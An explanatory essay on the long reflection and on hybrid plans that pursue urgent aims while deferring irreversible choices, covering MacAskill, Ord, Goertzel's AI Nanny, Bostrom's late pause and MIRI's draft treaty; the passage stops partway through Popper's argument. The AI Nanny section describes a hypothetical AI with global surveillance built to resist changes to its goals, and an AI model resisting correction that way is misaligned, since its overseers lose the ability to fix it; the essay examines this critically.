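# Acting on urgent, widely shared aims while deferring irreversible choices

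## The long reflection and the objection that waiting is not neutral

The long reflection is a proposed period in which humanity, already safe from extinction and permanent collapse, would work out what is valuable before making irreversible choices. The usual example is settling other star systems. Proposed lengths range from centuries to millions of years. The philosopher William MacAskill described the idea under this name in interviews in 2018, and Toby Ord, another Oxford philosopher, made it the middle stage of a plan for humanity in *The Precipice* (2020), a book about catastrophes from which humanity could never recover. Both men helped found effective altruism, a movement concerned with how to do the most good with limited money and time.

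Neither of them wants humanity to do nothing but think, since the long reflection cannot begin until people have dealt with the largest dangers. Still, a very long wait leaves open what happens to those who would suffer or die during it. Hybrid plans try to address this problem. They call for acting now on some aims, such as reducing severe harm, and postponing only the choices that no one could undo.

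### Moral uncertainty

The case for waiting starts from moral uncertainty, which means having to act while unsure which moral view is correct. In Wiblin and Harris's *Will MacAskill fears our descendants will probably see us as moral monsters* (2018), an interview for the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, MacAskill gives the example of Aristotle, whom he describes as very clever, deeply committed to finding the moral truth and ahead of his time on many issues. Yet Aristotle thought that some people could have good things in life only if others were slaves, and that this justified slavery. MacAskill infers that "we probably have mistakes similar to that". The introduction to the interview adds the example of Kant, an early advocate of universal democracy who also ranked the races by moral worth.

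This is an argument from track record. Aristotle and Kant were intelligent and sincere and still made serious moral errors, and it is hard to name a protection that people now have and those two lacked. One candidate is the argument and reform since then, as the abolition of slavery is some evidence that moral views improve. A writer at Forethought, a research group that works on preparing for advanced AI, replies in *For A Deep Reflection* that past societies also thought they had escaped major moral error, and they were wrong. The reply seems fair, but it supports only the claim that serious errors remain, not that reflection would find them. In a passage quoted in MichaelA's *Quotes about the long reflection* (2020), MacAskill grants that his conclusion also needs the premise that people can make at least some progress in moral philosophy. A blogger doubted even that in *Reading List Preview*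 (2022). Without some prior idea of what better morals look like, a society can see that its values have changed but cannot tell whether they have improved.

For acting in the meantime, MacAskill borrows a rule from ordinary uncertainty about facts. If someone offers you a beer that is 99 per cent likely to be delicious and 1 per cent likely to be poisoned, you refuse, because death is far more than 99 times as bad as the beer is good. The rule is to multiply the value of each outcome by its probability, add up the results, and choose the action with the highest total. MacAskill would treat moral views the same way, by giving each view a probability, asking how good or bad the action is on that view, and taking the weighted sum. He contrasts this with reasoning like a football fan, which means picking a favourite theory and acting as though it were certain.

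The rule has trouble with views that do not share a scale. Suppose one moral theory requires killing one person to save five and another forbids it. The wrong choice is serious under both, but neither theory determines which has more at stake. The rule also faces a problem that MacAskill calls fanaticism. If one theory makes lying infinitely wrong, then even a one-in-a-million credence in that theory is enough to forbid a lie that would save a hundred lives. The missing common scale matters a good deal for the long reflection, because we need some way to compare what different views lose by waiting.

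MacAskill's practical advice does not depend on solving all this. He recommends doing more moral research and keeping options open so that later people can use the findings.

### The long reflection in MacAskill and Ord

As MacAskill described it in the January 2018 interview, the long reflection begins once humanity has cut the risk of extinction to basically zero and has far more knowledge and technology than today. People then put off moving to the stars, or building civilisation in any particular way, while perhaps 10 billion of them spend 10,000 years debating what is of value. MacAskill thought this a trivial amount of time for a species that may last billions of years, and compared it to a person thinking for a few minutes before choosing a career. If anything, the comparison understates the length of the reflection, since 10,000 years out of a billion is one part in 100,000, or about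 seven hours in a life of eighty years.

He also had a political reason. People disagree about the best future, and he wanted a goal that people with very different values could support. So he asked for "as little locked in as possible" during the period, including the method of moral inquiry. The only commitments would be to things that look good on almost any moral view, such as better empirical understanding, more capacity for empathy and more cooperation. Hybrid plans need aims that are robust in this sense.

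By September 2018, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill*, the proposed long reflection had grown to perhaps a million years. On the question of where society ought to be heading, MacAskill said, "the key thing is to punt it". As an example of closing options off, he described people with obedient AI systems running the economy who simply tell them to figure out what is right and then do it. He called this reckless, although he is sympathetic to the idea that there are moral truths to be found. He preferred AI systems that offer arguments while people keep the final judgement, at least for a very long time. He thought it very unlikely that events would go the way he hoped.

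These accounts are unclear about where today's urgent problems fit. In September 2018 MacAskill described a future in which humanity had "maybe" fixed poverty and other particularly bad problems on the way to safety. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *William MacAskill* episode, he described the reflection as a time after scarcity, when people no longer have the urgent problems of today. Relieving poverty is a welcome by-product in the first account but part of the reflection period in the second. People now in severe poverty have a strong interest in which account a plan adopts.

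Ord's strategy has three phases: reaching existential security, the long reflection, and achieving humanity's potential. *What is existential security*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, collects his definitions. An existential risk is one that threatens to destroy humanity's long-term potential, and existential security is "a place where existential risk is low and stays low". Reaching it requires people to get out of immediate danger and build lasting safeguards so that new dangers do not accumulate.

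The argument depends mostly on the words "stays low". If the risk held steady at 1 per cent per century, humanity would last another 100 centuries on average, and over a long enough future catastrophe would be practically certain. If the risk instead started at 1 per cent and fell by a tenth each century, to 0.9 per cent, then 0.81 per cent, and so on, the chance of surviving every century would be 0.99 × 0.991 × 0.9919 and so on, which converges to about 90.5 per cent. Ord therefore asks for a downward trend rather than zero risk, which he considers impossible.

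The reflection comes next. In the passages that the *Reading List Preview* blogger copied from the book, Ord's aim for it is a final answer to which future is best. That may be the moral truth, if there is one, or else the answer on which people would converge under ideal reflection. If they would never converge, the aim becomes the best available conciliation between the remaining views. Ord guesses that it would be worth spending "centuries (or more)" on this before any major irreversible change. EA Forum's *Long reflection* lists higher estimates from other writers, of tens of thousands and of millions of years.

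Ord thinks the order is workable because humanity needs to avoid the worlds that are clearly among the worst, but does not need to discover the fundamental nature of goodness now. It "can set some things aside for later", he said in the Future of Life Institute's *The Precipice* episode. This assumes that people can recognise terrible outcomes long before they agree on the best one. Hybrid plans rely on the same assumption and apply it to more than extinction.

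### Lock-in and option value

Lock-in is a state in which values, institutions or a distribution of power become very hard to change for a very long time. Ord sorts existential catastrophes by what gets locked in: a world without humans, a world without civilisation, or a civilisation stuck in a terrible form. Lock-in can also happen without any event that people at the time would call a disaster. The Forethought writer argues that if humans had gone to the stars a few hundred years ago, they might have spread slavery across the galaxy, and that sixty years ago they would have spread segregation. Settlers today might spread factory farming. In September 2018, MacAskill worried that a sudden leap to AI as capable as humans could put huge power into very few hands, and that the long-run future might then follow the idiosyncratic preferences of those few.

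Fear of lock-in is usually a reason to wait, but it can also be a reason to hurry. The notes to a later 80,000 Hours episode with MacAskill include the warning that a bad practice, if people fail to eliminate it now, "may be with us forever". On that reasoning, people should end a practice they already know is bad before lock-in, rather than leave it alone to keep options open.

Option value is the worth of keeping a choice open until one knows more. Suppose a town can fell an old wood and build on the land, for a gain of 10. There is a one-in-five chance that the wood shelters a rare species, in which case keeping it is worth 30; otherwise keeping it is worth nothing. Preserving the wood for good has an expected value of 6, so on present knowledge the town should build. But a survey next year will show whether the species is there. If the town waits, it has a one-in-five chance of keeping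 a wood worth 30 and a four-in-five chance of building for a gain of 10, an expected value of 14. That is 4 more than building today, so the town should wait as long as it loses less than 4 from a year's delay. This result depends on the survey being informative, on next year's council acting on it, and above all on how much is lost by waiting, which is the subject of the main objection to the long reflection.

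### What waiting costs

Keeping options open favors some moral views over others, though it can sound neutral, because waiting has downsides that people with different moral views weigh differently.

For someone who cares about all the value the future could hold over billions of years, waiting loses very little. Entire galaxies recede beyond humanity's reach as the universe expands, but Ord points out that the relative loss is only about one part in five billion a year. At that rate, a century of waiting would forfeit one part in 50 million of humanity's potential, and even MacAskill's million years would forfeit about one part in 5,000. Cutting extinction risk by a fiftieth of a percentage point would make up for the million-year loss.

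Few people now alive will live to see the end of a century-long delay. Person-affecting views hold, roughly, that what matters is how things go for particular people, so creating happy lives in the far future does not make up for what those people lose. The philosopher Nick Bostrom explores such a stance in a working paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (2026), which compares developing superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than humans, to risky surgery for a condition that will otherwise be fatal. Mindplex's *Bostrom on AI development* cites his figure of some 170,000 deaths a day, or about 62 million a year. In his models, people now alive often do better to accept even a high probability of catastrophe than a long delay. Giving extra weight to the worst off shortens the best waiting time further.

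Bostrom does not offer this as an overall verdict. In the online version of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he warns that he has left out the impersonal perspective, on which the main aim is to minimise existential risk. Replying to a critic under the same post, he said that he would not endorse the person-affecting stance all things considered. He thinks it may still deserve a caucus in a "moral parliament", an imagined assembly in which rival moral views hold seats and bargain. He is also writing about the timing of a technology rather than of space settlement, and how much people lose by waiting depends heavily on what they postpone. Most people alive today would lose little if nobody left for another star in the next hundred years, but they would lose a great deal if medicine were held back for that long.

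Delay also troubles those whose first concern is to prevent suffering, but for a different reason. Lukas Gloor, in an article that MichaelA quotes, considers the advice that such people should simply help humanity survive, since its wiser descendants can decline to settle space if they conclude that suffering matters most. Gloor answers that this protects against bad futures only when careful altruists are in control, and they would avert most of those futures anyway. He expects most future suffering to come from cases where events pass a point of no return and compassionate people never get control. Work on those cases has to happen early, because "later" may be too late. He accepts that option value still makes preventing extinction quite a bit more important, but by less than others have claimed.

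Reaching safety may also require permanent choices. According to the EA Forum entry, Felix Stocker and the economist Robin Hanson have both objected that virtually eliminating existential risk would almost certainly take large, irreversible decisions about space, global governance and cognitive enhancement. Supporters of the long reflection want to defer exactly those decisions. Stocker argues in *Reflecting on the Long Reflection*, for example, that if people must change their own nature through augmentation to become safe, they may already have ruled out the best future. Critics also worry about the authority that would have to enforce the wait.

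One way to reduce the losses from waiting is to shorten the wait. The Forethought writer says that Ord never meant the long reflection as an exact proposal, and suggests that AI-assisted thinking might one day achieve more in a few years than humans could in 1,000. People now alive would lose far less from a wait of a few years than from a wait of a century, but the loss would still be real, and the suggestion depends on AI systems learning to reason well about ethics. MacAskill now worries that change will come too fast. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he described AI driving at least a century's worth of technological development in a decade while human institutions fail to keep pace, and he recommended slowing that development down. If his forecast is right, decisions that he once placed after existential security could arrive within a few years, before either security or reflection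 is in place.

Hybrid plans respond to this objection by deferring only some choices. Each has an urgent list of actions that it permits or requires during the waiting period, and a deferred list of choices that it postpones until after reflection. MacAskill's later notion of viatopia, an intermediate society that is on track for a near-best future without having fixed what that future is, belongs to this family. Under a hybrid plan, a person who cares mainly about people now alive benefits at once, possibly a good deal. But they still lose whatever they would have gained from a faster course, so the first question about any hybrid plan is whether the early action makes up for that loss.

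The second is who chooses the early actions. Ord writes that after reaching safety "we" can reflect on what we truly desire. The *Reading List Preview* blogger asked who this "we" is, fearing that a process run by reflective people would leave out the values of everyone less inclined to reflect. Whoever draws up a list of urgent actions can leave out other people's values in the same way, and must choose before the reflection has begun.

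## Plans that combine urgent action with deferral

A hybrid plan has an urgent list, a deferred list, a sorting rule and an ending rule. The sorting rule determines which list an action belongs on, and the ending rule sets when the deferral ends or who can renew it.

Governments could plan to end extreme poverty and prevent engineered pandemics (outbreaks of diseases deliberately made deadlier or more contagious) now, while postponing interstellar settlement and any permanent world constitution. This plan has a list of urgent aims and a list of deferred choices, but no rule for sorting proposals that its designers did not foresee. For example, the surest way to prevent engineered pandemics might be a world agency that can inspect every biology laboratory, and the agency might work only if no country can ever leave it. It would serve an urgent aim, but its charter would be part of a permanent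 world constitution. Without a sorting rule, people will classify the agency as urgent or irreversible according to whether they favour or fear it.

It also matters whether a plan permits the actions on its urgent list or requires them. A plan that only permits poverty relief does not help poor people unless somebody chooses to pay for it. If early action is supposed to make up for what people lose by waiting, permitting it is worth much less than requiring it.

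### The AI Nanny

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel published the earliest of these designs, and one of the most complete, in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?* (2011). He wanted humanity to survive long enough to have a good Singularity, the point at which AI far smarter than humans transforms the world. He thought that nobody could halt technology, that it would let small groups do more and more damage, and that nobody knew how to build a vastly superhuman AI that would reliably stay friendly. So he proposed a less powerful AI to keep order in the meantime, perhaps as far above humans in intelligence as humans are above apes, with access to worldwide surveillance and control over a huge number of robots.

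The Nanny's builders would program it with urgent goals. It must help abolish disease, involuntary death and the scarcity of ordinary goods such as food, water and housing. Goertzel relies on these goals when he asks what would happen if somebody found a safe route to the Singularity after only 20 years, with 180 years still to wait. He answers that people can be patient, because they would not be dying in the interim and would be having a pretty good time. This works only if the Nanny succeeds at medicine, since if it kept the peace but could not cure ageing, nearly everyone alive at the launch would die before the wait was over.

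The plan mainly defers the Singularity, and two of the Nanny's programmed goals determine which choices are deferred. It must prevent technologies that would threaten its ability to carry out its other goals, and it must have a strong inhibition against actions that a strong majority of humans would oppose if they knew about them in advance. Neither goal depends on whether people could undo the action. The Nanny would have no clear reason to stop a permanent world constitution that most people wanted, but it might well stop interstellar settlers, who could build a rival AI out of its reach.

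The Nanny must hand over control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years, a number Goertzel calls somewhat arbitrary. If people still do not know how to proceed by then, he suggests launching the Nanny again for another couple of hundred years, perhaps with a better condition for handing over. The time limit lets people work out what the successor should be like, but it already assumes that a smarter machine will take over. His later journal article, *Should humanity build a global AI nanny to delay the singularity* (2012), also covers a Nanny that would prevent the Singularity for ever, which would turn the deferral into a final decision.

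The biggest problem is that the Nanny would itself be very hard to undo. Its builders would give it a strong inhibition against changing its goals. It would have to consider suggestions that it had misinterpreted those goals, but that wouldn't help if it had correctly understood a badly chosen goal. Goertzel considers what would happen if someone spotted a fatal flaw just after the launch, and answers only "Oops." He also concedes that installing the Nanny would require something close to a world government, either through unusual cooperation between the most powerful states or through one party acting without anyone's permission. He calls the idea odious but defends it as better than the realistic alternatives. He may be right, but a plan meant to avoid irreversible choices should defer launching the Nanny.

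### The provisos in Ord and MacAskill

Ord and MacAskill start from the long reflection and add exceptions to it. MacAskill's exception is fixing poverty on the way to safety. Ord goes further in passages from *The Precipice* that MichaelA quotes, writing that life and most kinds of progress would carry on during the reflection. He compares the period to the Renaissance, when intellectual projects ran for centuries across many fields.

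Ord's terms therefore permit anything that does not risk a major irreversible mistake and defer the rest. He requires work on engineered pandemics, because they are among the dangers humanity must overcome to reach existential security, but he does not require poverty relief. His terms would allow the poverty-and-pandemics plan, but they would also allow a century in which nobody did anything about poverty.

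Ord also allows that some ethical questions about the long-term future may be even more urgent than existential security, in which case people cannot leave them until later. He says people should look for such questions and explore them while working towards safety. Gloor's worry about suffering that becomes unavoidable before compassionate people get control seems to raise one. If he is right, then before people reach safety they need at least a provisional view on how much suffering matters.

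Under Ord's sorting rule, people must be "sufficiently confident in the broad shape" of what they are aiming at before taking any action that could plausibly lock in substantial aspects of humanity's future. They could still do things that they are already very confident are good or that are relatively minor, as MichaelA explained to a reader who thought that nobody could do anything with long-term effects for 10,000 years.

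This works for easy cases, such as going ahead with poverty relief while interstellar settlement waits. The laboratory agency is harder, because people could be very confident that preventing pandemics is good and still doubt that a permanent agency is. The phrase "sufficiently confident" does not specify how much confidence is needed or who judges whether people have reached it.

Ord suggests a softer kind of commitment for some hard cases. He likes the principle of minimising lock-in, but he notes that some options would destroy many others, and deliberate human extinction is the clearest example. Instead of abolishing such an option for good, people could delay their ability to choose it or require a large supermajority. He would treat the commitment to avoid existential catastrophe in the same way, much like a national constitution, which later generations can change only with great difficulty.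 On this model, the laboratory agency could have an exit that requires long notice and a large majority, and its supporters would have to show that it still worked.

Ord says that people would not need to finish the reflection before moving forward, so they could make each irreversible choice once they were confident enough about it. They might adopt a lasting constitution in one century and settle other galaxies much later, since Ord thinks projects on that scale could justify even longer thought.

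The same reader also asked how anyone could stop people from acting unilaterally, short of a totalitarian world government. MichaelA replied that nobody seemed to have a detailed answer, but that a humanity that had reached the long reflection would be more likely to have found one, because avoiding existential catastrophe takes similar powers of restraint. That is plausible, but it means people would have to build those powers before the reflection could guide their use.

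### Viatopia and protopianism

MacAskill presents the long reflection as one version of a more general idea, viatopia. He compares viatopia to the position of travellers lost in the wilderness, who do not know where they should end up but know they should climb to higher ground and look around.

MacAskill describes what such a society needs by borrowing from the political philosopher John Rawls, who used "primary goods" to mean things that rational people want whatever else they want, such as health and freedom of thought. MacAskill suggests that there are societal primary goods too. His provisional list includes material abundance, scientific knowledge and technological capability, the ability to coordinate to avoid war, the ability to gain from trade, and very low levels of catastrophic risk. He adds that, to help steer itself, a society should keep a wide variety of futures possible, encourage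 people to reflect on their values, and arrange its debates so that better arguments win over time. It should also be stable enough that nobody can easily overturn these arrangements, although that stability is a mild form of lock-in.

Most of these conditions describe a society as a whole and specify little about who gets what. One reader suggested that markets might be the best route to viatopia if governments kept them competitive and taxed harmful side effects. Another replied that markets without failures can still leave billions of people in poverty, and the first agreed that redistribution was also important. The list likewise leaves room for poverty, because a society can have material abundance while some of its members are destitute. To rule that out, the list would need to include a welfare floor, a guaranteed minimum for everyone.

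MacAskill contrasts viatopia with two other approaches. Utopians work out what an ideal society would be and aim for it. He thinks their record is bad, because supposed utopias have so often looked appalling to later generations. Protopians solve the most urgent problems one by one, without a big picture of the destination. The futurist Kevin Kelly coined their name, and the philosopher Karl Popper had earlier called the same approach "piecemeal engineering". MacAskill sees a lot in its favour, but he thinks it gives people no way to prioritise when many huge problems arrive at once. His example is whether to speed up AI to cure disease sooner, or to slow it down and invest in wisdom and security. Protopians might choose the earlier cures at the expense of the long term.

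Protopians would presumably also work on abundance, knowledge and safety, so the two approaches would probably recommend the same actions on ending poverty and preventing pandemics. They would disagree about whether countries should be able to leave the laboratory agency. A protopian who regarded pandemics as the most urgent problem could accept an agency that no country can leave, if that version worked best. A viatopian would accept somewhat weaker protection to keep an exit open, and would also fund better public deliberation even when no emergency called for it. A protopian can reply that losing options is an urgent problem too, which removes most of the disagreement. But protopians would have to notice the loss in each case, whereas viatopians look for it from the start.

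Viatopia thus provides a test for the urgent list, which is whether something is useful whatever future people are aiming for. For the deferred list, it provides only the advice to preserve options, with no guidance on how much people should give up to preserve one. People in a viatopia would be on track for an excellent future, but the definition includes no rule for deciding when they know enough to commit to one.

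### Reaching advanced AI quickly and then pausing

Bostrom treats building artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that can match humans at most kinds of thinking, as urgent, though many designers of other plans would defer it. In his 2026 proposal, which he sums up as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", developers would move quickly towards this technology and then be ready to pause briefly before deploying it at full scale.

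Pausing late helps because safety researchers learn faster once the system exists. Before then, they can only study weaker precursors and develop techniques they hope will carry over. Afterwards, they can probe the real system under controlled conditions, raise its capabilities slowly and use it to speed up their own research. Bostrom expects a burst of progress at first and slower gains once researchers have solved the easier problems. A month of waiting therefore improves safety more just after the system is built than it would earlier or much later, and in many of his models the best pause lasts months or a few years.

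Of the plans considered so far, this one has the most carefully worked-out ending rule. Developers would launch if safety tests gave good enough results and keep working if the tests kept failing, with no launch date fixed in advance. Bostrom assumes that the tests can usually tell a clearly terrible system from one that is not obviously terrible, but cannot reliably tell a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe from a 20 per cent risk. He adds that testing helps only if the people in charge are willing to change their decision based on the results.

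How the pause ends also depends on who starts it. A leading developer that pauses alone can wait only until a competitor catches up, so its pause ends by itself. A government moratorium can last longer, and Bostrom thinks a tightly enforced international ban carries the greatest danger of becoming permanent.

This is a narrow hybrid plan. It defers only full deployment, so it needs no rule for deciding which choices to defer. It contains no separate measures against poverty or pandemics, and people get the promised medical benefits only if the launch goes well. A pause of months for safety tests also leaves little time to work out what is valuable, while a successful superintelligence might make space settlement and new forms of government possible very soon afterwards. Postponing those choices would require another plan for the period after the launch. Bostrom says that his analysis does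 not on its own support any particular policy.

### Halting superintelligence while permitting narrower AI

Campaigners for a halt would keep today's AI and defer superintelligence. An October 2025 statement signed by tens of thousands of people called for a prohibition on superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably, and strong public support for doing so. Lord Hunt, in *Why we need a moratorium on superintelligence research*, urged the British government to lead an effort along these lines. The statement's rule for ending the halt differs from Bostrom's because it requires public support, so passing every safety test would not be enough.

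The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, has developed this idea in the most detail. Its researchers expect superintelligence built with present methods to cause human extinction. In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, Barnett and Scher (2025) proposed an "off switch", meaning the technical, legal and institutional means to stop AI development on demand. They expected it to lead to a global halt, possibly lasting decades, until the field had justified confidence that progress could resume without catastrophic risk. They noted that a halt would delay AI's benefits and is not a complete strategy, among other drawbacks.

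Later that year Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty that would regulate the training of AI models by the number of arithmetic operations it takes. Developers could train freely below 10²² operations and would need approval and monitoring between 10²² and 10²⁴. Above 10²⁴, the treaty would forbid training. That limit is low, since GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, took more than 10²⁵ operations according to MIRI's *Summary* (2026) of the draft. People could go on using existing models.

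A limit of this kind becomes less effective over time, because better algorithms reach the same capability with fewer operations. Scher and colleagues cite a trend in which the number needed falls by two-thirds each year. At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²² in a little over four years, and developers could then reach it without approval. The draft therefore also restricts research that would advance general AI capabilities towards superintelligence or make cheating harder to detect.

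Narrower uses of AI would stay legal under the draft treaty. MIRI lists medical diagnosis, scientific discovery and industrial automation, and Scher and colleagues mention self-driving cars. A technical body, with staff from the signatory states, would decide which research to restrict and could authorise some specialised training runs, for instance for medical purposes. An Executive Council, at first just the United States and China, could veto its decisions. The draft therefore has both a test and a body to apply it, which the other plans lack. The line between permitted and prohibited uses is still not clear-cut, because scientific discovery is permitted but an AI system that was very good at science in general would be close to what the treaty is meant to prevent.

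Scher and colleagues are less specific about when the halt would end. Conditions for lifting the restrictions "may include" a research field that has been solving problems in AI alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals that people intend) for years, agreement that its methods would work on superintelligence, strong controls on misuse and a single, globally monitored development project. Leaders might add conditions about unemployment or the concentration of power. Signatories would hold a review conference every three years, but fundamental changes would need consensus on the Executive Council, and the draft has no expiry date. If the United States wanted to resume and China did not, the halt would continue unless one of them withdrew, which takes twelve months' notice. Scher and colleagues defend the long horizon by arguing that nobody knows how hard alignment is and that leaders who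 prepare for a long halt can still choose a shorter one.

They also accept that the agreement would forgo some beneficial AI. It would reduce one catastrophic risk and permit other useful work, but it would not require anyone to do that work. Someone with an incurable disease would benefit only if somebody built the permitted medical systems and those systems were good enough without further general progress in AI. The halt also would not postpone other irreversible choices, such as governments founding a permanent world state.

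Lawmakers have begun to propose simpler bans. Perrigo (2026), in *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI*, reported on bills in the United States and Britain. The British bill, which Alex Sobel MP introduced on 8 September 2026, would ban superintelligence at home and require the government to seek an international ban, according to Andrea Miotti in *Superintelligent AI is an extinction risk. We must ban it*. Miotti's campaign group, ControlAI, has also circulated an American draft that would forbid superintelligence but allow other AI development for defence and competitiveness. This seems to allow much more than MIRI's proposal. Any such ban also needs a way to recognise superintelligence before anyone builds it, which is why Scher and colleagues count operations and restrict research.

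### How the plans compare

Only the draft treaty gives a detailed rule for deciding what to do now and what to defer. Goertzel gives a partial rule that ignores reversibility, and Ord states a principle without setting a threshold or saying who would judge. Viatopia has a test for urgent aims but none for choices to defer. Bostrom doesn't need a rule because he defers a single decision. Plans that defer more choices tend to have vaguer rules, probably because inspectors can count the operations in a training run, but nobody has a comparable measure of how far a law or a settlement in space would lock in the future. The poverty-and-pandemics plan defers choices that lack such a measure, so its designers would have to start from something like Ord's principle and add a threshold and a judge.

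| Plan | Urgent list | Deferred list | Sorting rule | Ending or renewal rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Poverty-and-pandemics plan | End extreme poverty; prevent engineered pandemics | Interstellar settlement; permanent world constitution | Blank | Blank |
| Goertzel's AI Nanny | Required: help abolish disease, involuntary death and scarcity | The Singularity; technologies that threaten the Nanny's goals | Partial: threat to the Nanny's goals; likely opposition of a strong majority | Handover to a more intelligent AI within 200 years; possible relaunch |
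| Ord and MacAskill's long reflection | Required: existential security. Permitted: most of ordinary life and progress, including poverty relief | Actions that could lock in much of the future | A principle: wait until sufficiently confident; no threshold or judge | Choice by choice, as confidence grows |
| MacAskill's viatopia | Societal primary goods; better reflection and debate | The final form of society | For urgent aims only: useful whatever the destination | Blank |
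| Bostrom's late pause | Rapid progress to advanced AI | Full deployment | Not needed: one deferred decision | Launch when safety tests are good enough |
| Draft treaty by Scher and colleagues | Required: prevent superintelligence. Permitted: existing models and narrow uses | Superintelligence and research towards it | Detailed: limits on training operations, plus research controls that a technical body updates | Suggested safety conditions; review every three years; no expiry date |

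## What makes an aim robust across moral views

Designers of hybrid plans usually defend their list of urgent aims by calling the aims robust, meaning that they hold up across many competing moral views. An aim can be robust in at least three ways. People with different moral theories may all endorse it, it may have high expected value when each moral view is weighted by its probability of being correct, or it may be useful to people whatever else they want. MacAskill has relied on all three at different times. Preventing a pandemic that could kill everyone comes close to meeting all three criteria, which makes them easy to treat as one, but other aims meet one and fail another.

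### Agreement for different reasons

People often agree about what to do while disagreeing about why. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein calls this an incompletely theorized agreement in *Political Conflict and Legal Agreement* (1994). People can vote for the same law protecting endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature itself, because they want stable ecosystems, or because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Sunstein also gives the example of the United States Sentencing Commission, whose seven members had to write sentencing guidelines. They could not agree on how to rank crimes by seriousness and had no evidence on how small changes in punishment affect crime, so they based the guidelines mainly on the average of past sentences. Sunstein adds that they may have agreed on something bad, since past sentences could reflect ignorance or prejudice.

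He thinks such agreements have advantages that would also suit a hybrid plan. People who lose a decision do not have to watch a court reject their whole moral outlook, and the law stays open to new moral ideas because nobody has fixed a final theory. Similarly, people could accept an urgent list for their own reasons and leave the deeper questions to the reflection. But the agreement might not last, because many of those reasons could lapse over a waiting period of centuries. For example, if chemists learned to make every useful compound in a laboratory, people who protected rare plants only for their medicines would have no reason to continue.

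Rawls had a related idea, the overlapping consensus, in which people with different religions and philosophies accept the same principles of political justice, each for reasons drawn from their own outlook. He wanted more than a truce, because a truce lasts only until one side grows strong enough to break it. Sunstein points out that Rawls hopes people who disagree about particulars can agree on abstractions, whereas Sunstein looks for agreement on particular cases despite disagreement about abstractions. Both kinds of agreement occur. Nearly everyone accepts that murder is wrong, for example, but people still disagree about abortion. "End extreme poverty" is an abstraction too, so its acceptance is weak evidence that people would accept a monthly payment to every poor household.

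In *The Idea of Justice*, Amartya Sen (2009) uses the term "plural grounding" for condemning something on several grounds without ranking them. He cites Edmund Burke's 1789 speech against Warren Hastings, who had run the East India Company's government in India. Burke accused Hastings of betraying Parliament's trust, dishonouring the British nation and destroying the rights and property of Indians, among other things. Sen's modern example is the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Different critics might object that the United Nations had not agreed to it, that the invading governments were badly informed, that American voters had received distorted information, or that the war would make the region more violent. They could all conclude that the invasion was a mistake without settling which objection mattered most.

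Sen does not think that reasons always converge like this. In his best-known example, recounted in an openDemocracy article, three children claim the same flute. One plays it best, one is the poorest and one made it. An impartial person could defend the principle behind each claim, but each principle gives the flute to a different child. Sen also remarks that Burke was rather unfair to Hastings and had earlier defended Robert Clive, who was far more responsible for plundering India. So someone can offer many separate reasons for a conclusion and still be wrong, particularly if the reasons all depend on the same mistaken facts.

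The Hastings and Iraq examples are both condemnations, which people can probably agree on more easily than positive proposals. Each critic needs only one decisive objection to reject a war, but critics have to accept the same alternative to decide what a government should do instead. Plural grounding may therefore support a hybrid plan's deferred list better than its urgent list.

### Expected value under moral uncertainty

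The second test does not require agreement. It applies the weighted sum that MacAskill recommends. If a person is considering an action *a* and has *n* moral views in mind, the expected value of the action is

EV(a) = p₁V₁(a) + p₂V₂(a) + … + pₙVₙ(a)

where pᵢ is the probability that view *i* is correct and Vᵢ(a) is how good the action is on that view. Suppose a government can spend a sum of money either on relieving poverty or on settling other star systems, and its advisers assign these made-up numbers:

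| Moral view | Probability | Poverty relief | Space settlement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only people alive now count | 0.5 | 10 | −5 |
| The worst off come first | 0.4 | 20 | −10 |
| All future lives count equally | 0.1 | 10 | 1,000 |
| **Expected value** | | **14** | **93.5** |

Poverty relief is good on all three views, so it passes the test of agreement. Space settlement is harmful on two views with a combined probability of 90 per cent, yet it ranks far above poverty relief when each view's stakes are weighted by its probability, because the stakes are so high on the remaining view. A government that ranked options this way would start on space settlement, which most hybrid plans postpone.

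But the advisers may have been wrong to credit settlement with the whole value of a future among the stars, since the government could still settle space later. By Ord's figure for receding galaxies, starting now would be worth only about 0.00002 more than starting in a hundred years. On the third view, the money would then be better spent on preventing extinction, since a civilisation that dies out cannot settle space. High-stakes views can dominate the calculation, but which aim they favour depends on whether people can still pursue the alternative afterwards.

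The advisers would also have to explain where the 1,000 came from when the views share no common scale. They could instead rescale each view so that its best option scores 1 and its worst 0. Poverty relief then has an expected value of 0.9 and settlement 0.1. But rescaling gives a view on which the whole future is at stake no more influence than an equally probable view on which the two options differ slightly. Since neither method is clearly right, an aim whose high score depends on the choice of method is not very robust.

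### Usefulness for almost any end

The third test does not require anyone to agree on a moral theory or assign probabilities to one. Rawls's primary goods, such as health and freedom of thought, pass it, as does MacAskill's societal version of them. A society that does not yet know what it values can still be fairly sure that it will need knowledge and peace.

People with terrible aims can use these goods too. Evan Williams (2015), in *The Possibility of an Ongoing Moral Catastrophe*, asks readers to imagine Genghis Khan with nuclear missiles. Technical knowledge is useful for almost any end, so it is dangerous when moral wisdom has not kept up. Some goods also help one group only at the expense of another. A country can use military superiority for nearly any purpose, but not all countries can have it at once. MacAskill partly avoids this problem by asking what would benefit a whole society,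 and by including the ability to avoid war.

The test for all-purpose goods also leaves out aims that almost everybody accepts. Relieving a dying patient's pain is good on nearly any moral view, but it does little to help a society achieve its other goals. If the designers of a hybrid plan included only all-purpose goods, they would have to justify palliative care by an indirect effect, such as making people more compassionate. A welfare floor therefore also needs support from the test of agreement.

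### Popper on urgent evils

Karl Popper, in *Utopia and Violence*, an address he gave in Brussels in 1947, argued that politicians should fight evils and not try to build an ideal society. His argument has roughly five steps:

1. Nobody can establish by science or pure reason which ideal society is best.
2. People who organise politics around rival ideals will therefore tend to suppress one another.
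3. Evils such as poverty and disease are here now, and the people who suffer from them can describe them.
4. People can therefore agree more easily about the worst evils than about the ideal society.
5. So governments should fight the most urgent evils directly and leave happiness to private effort.

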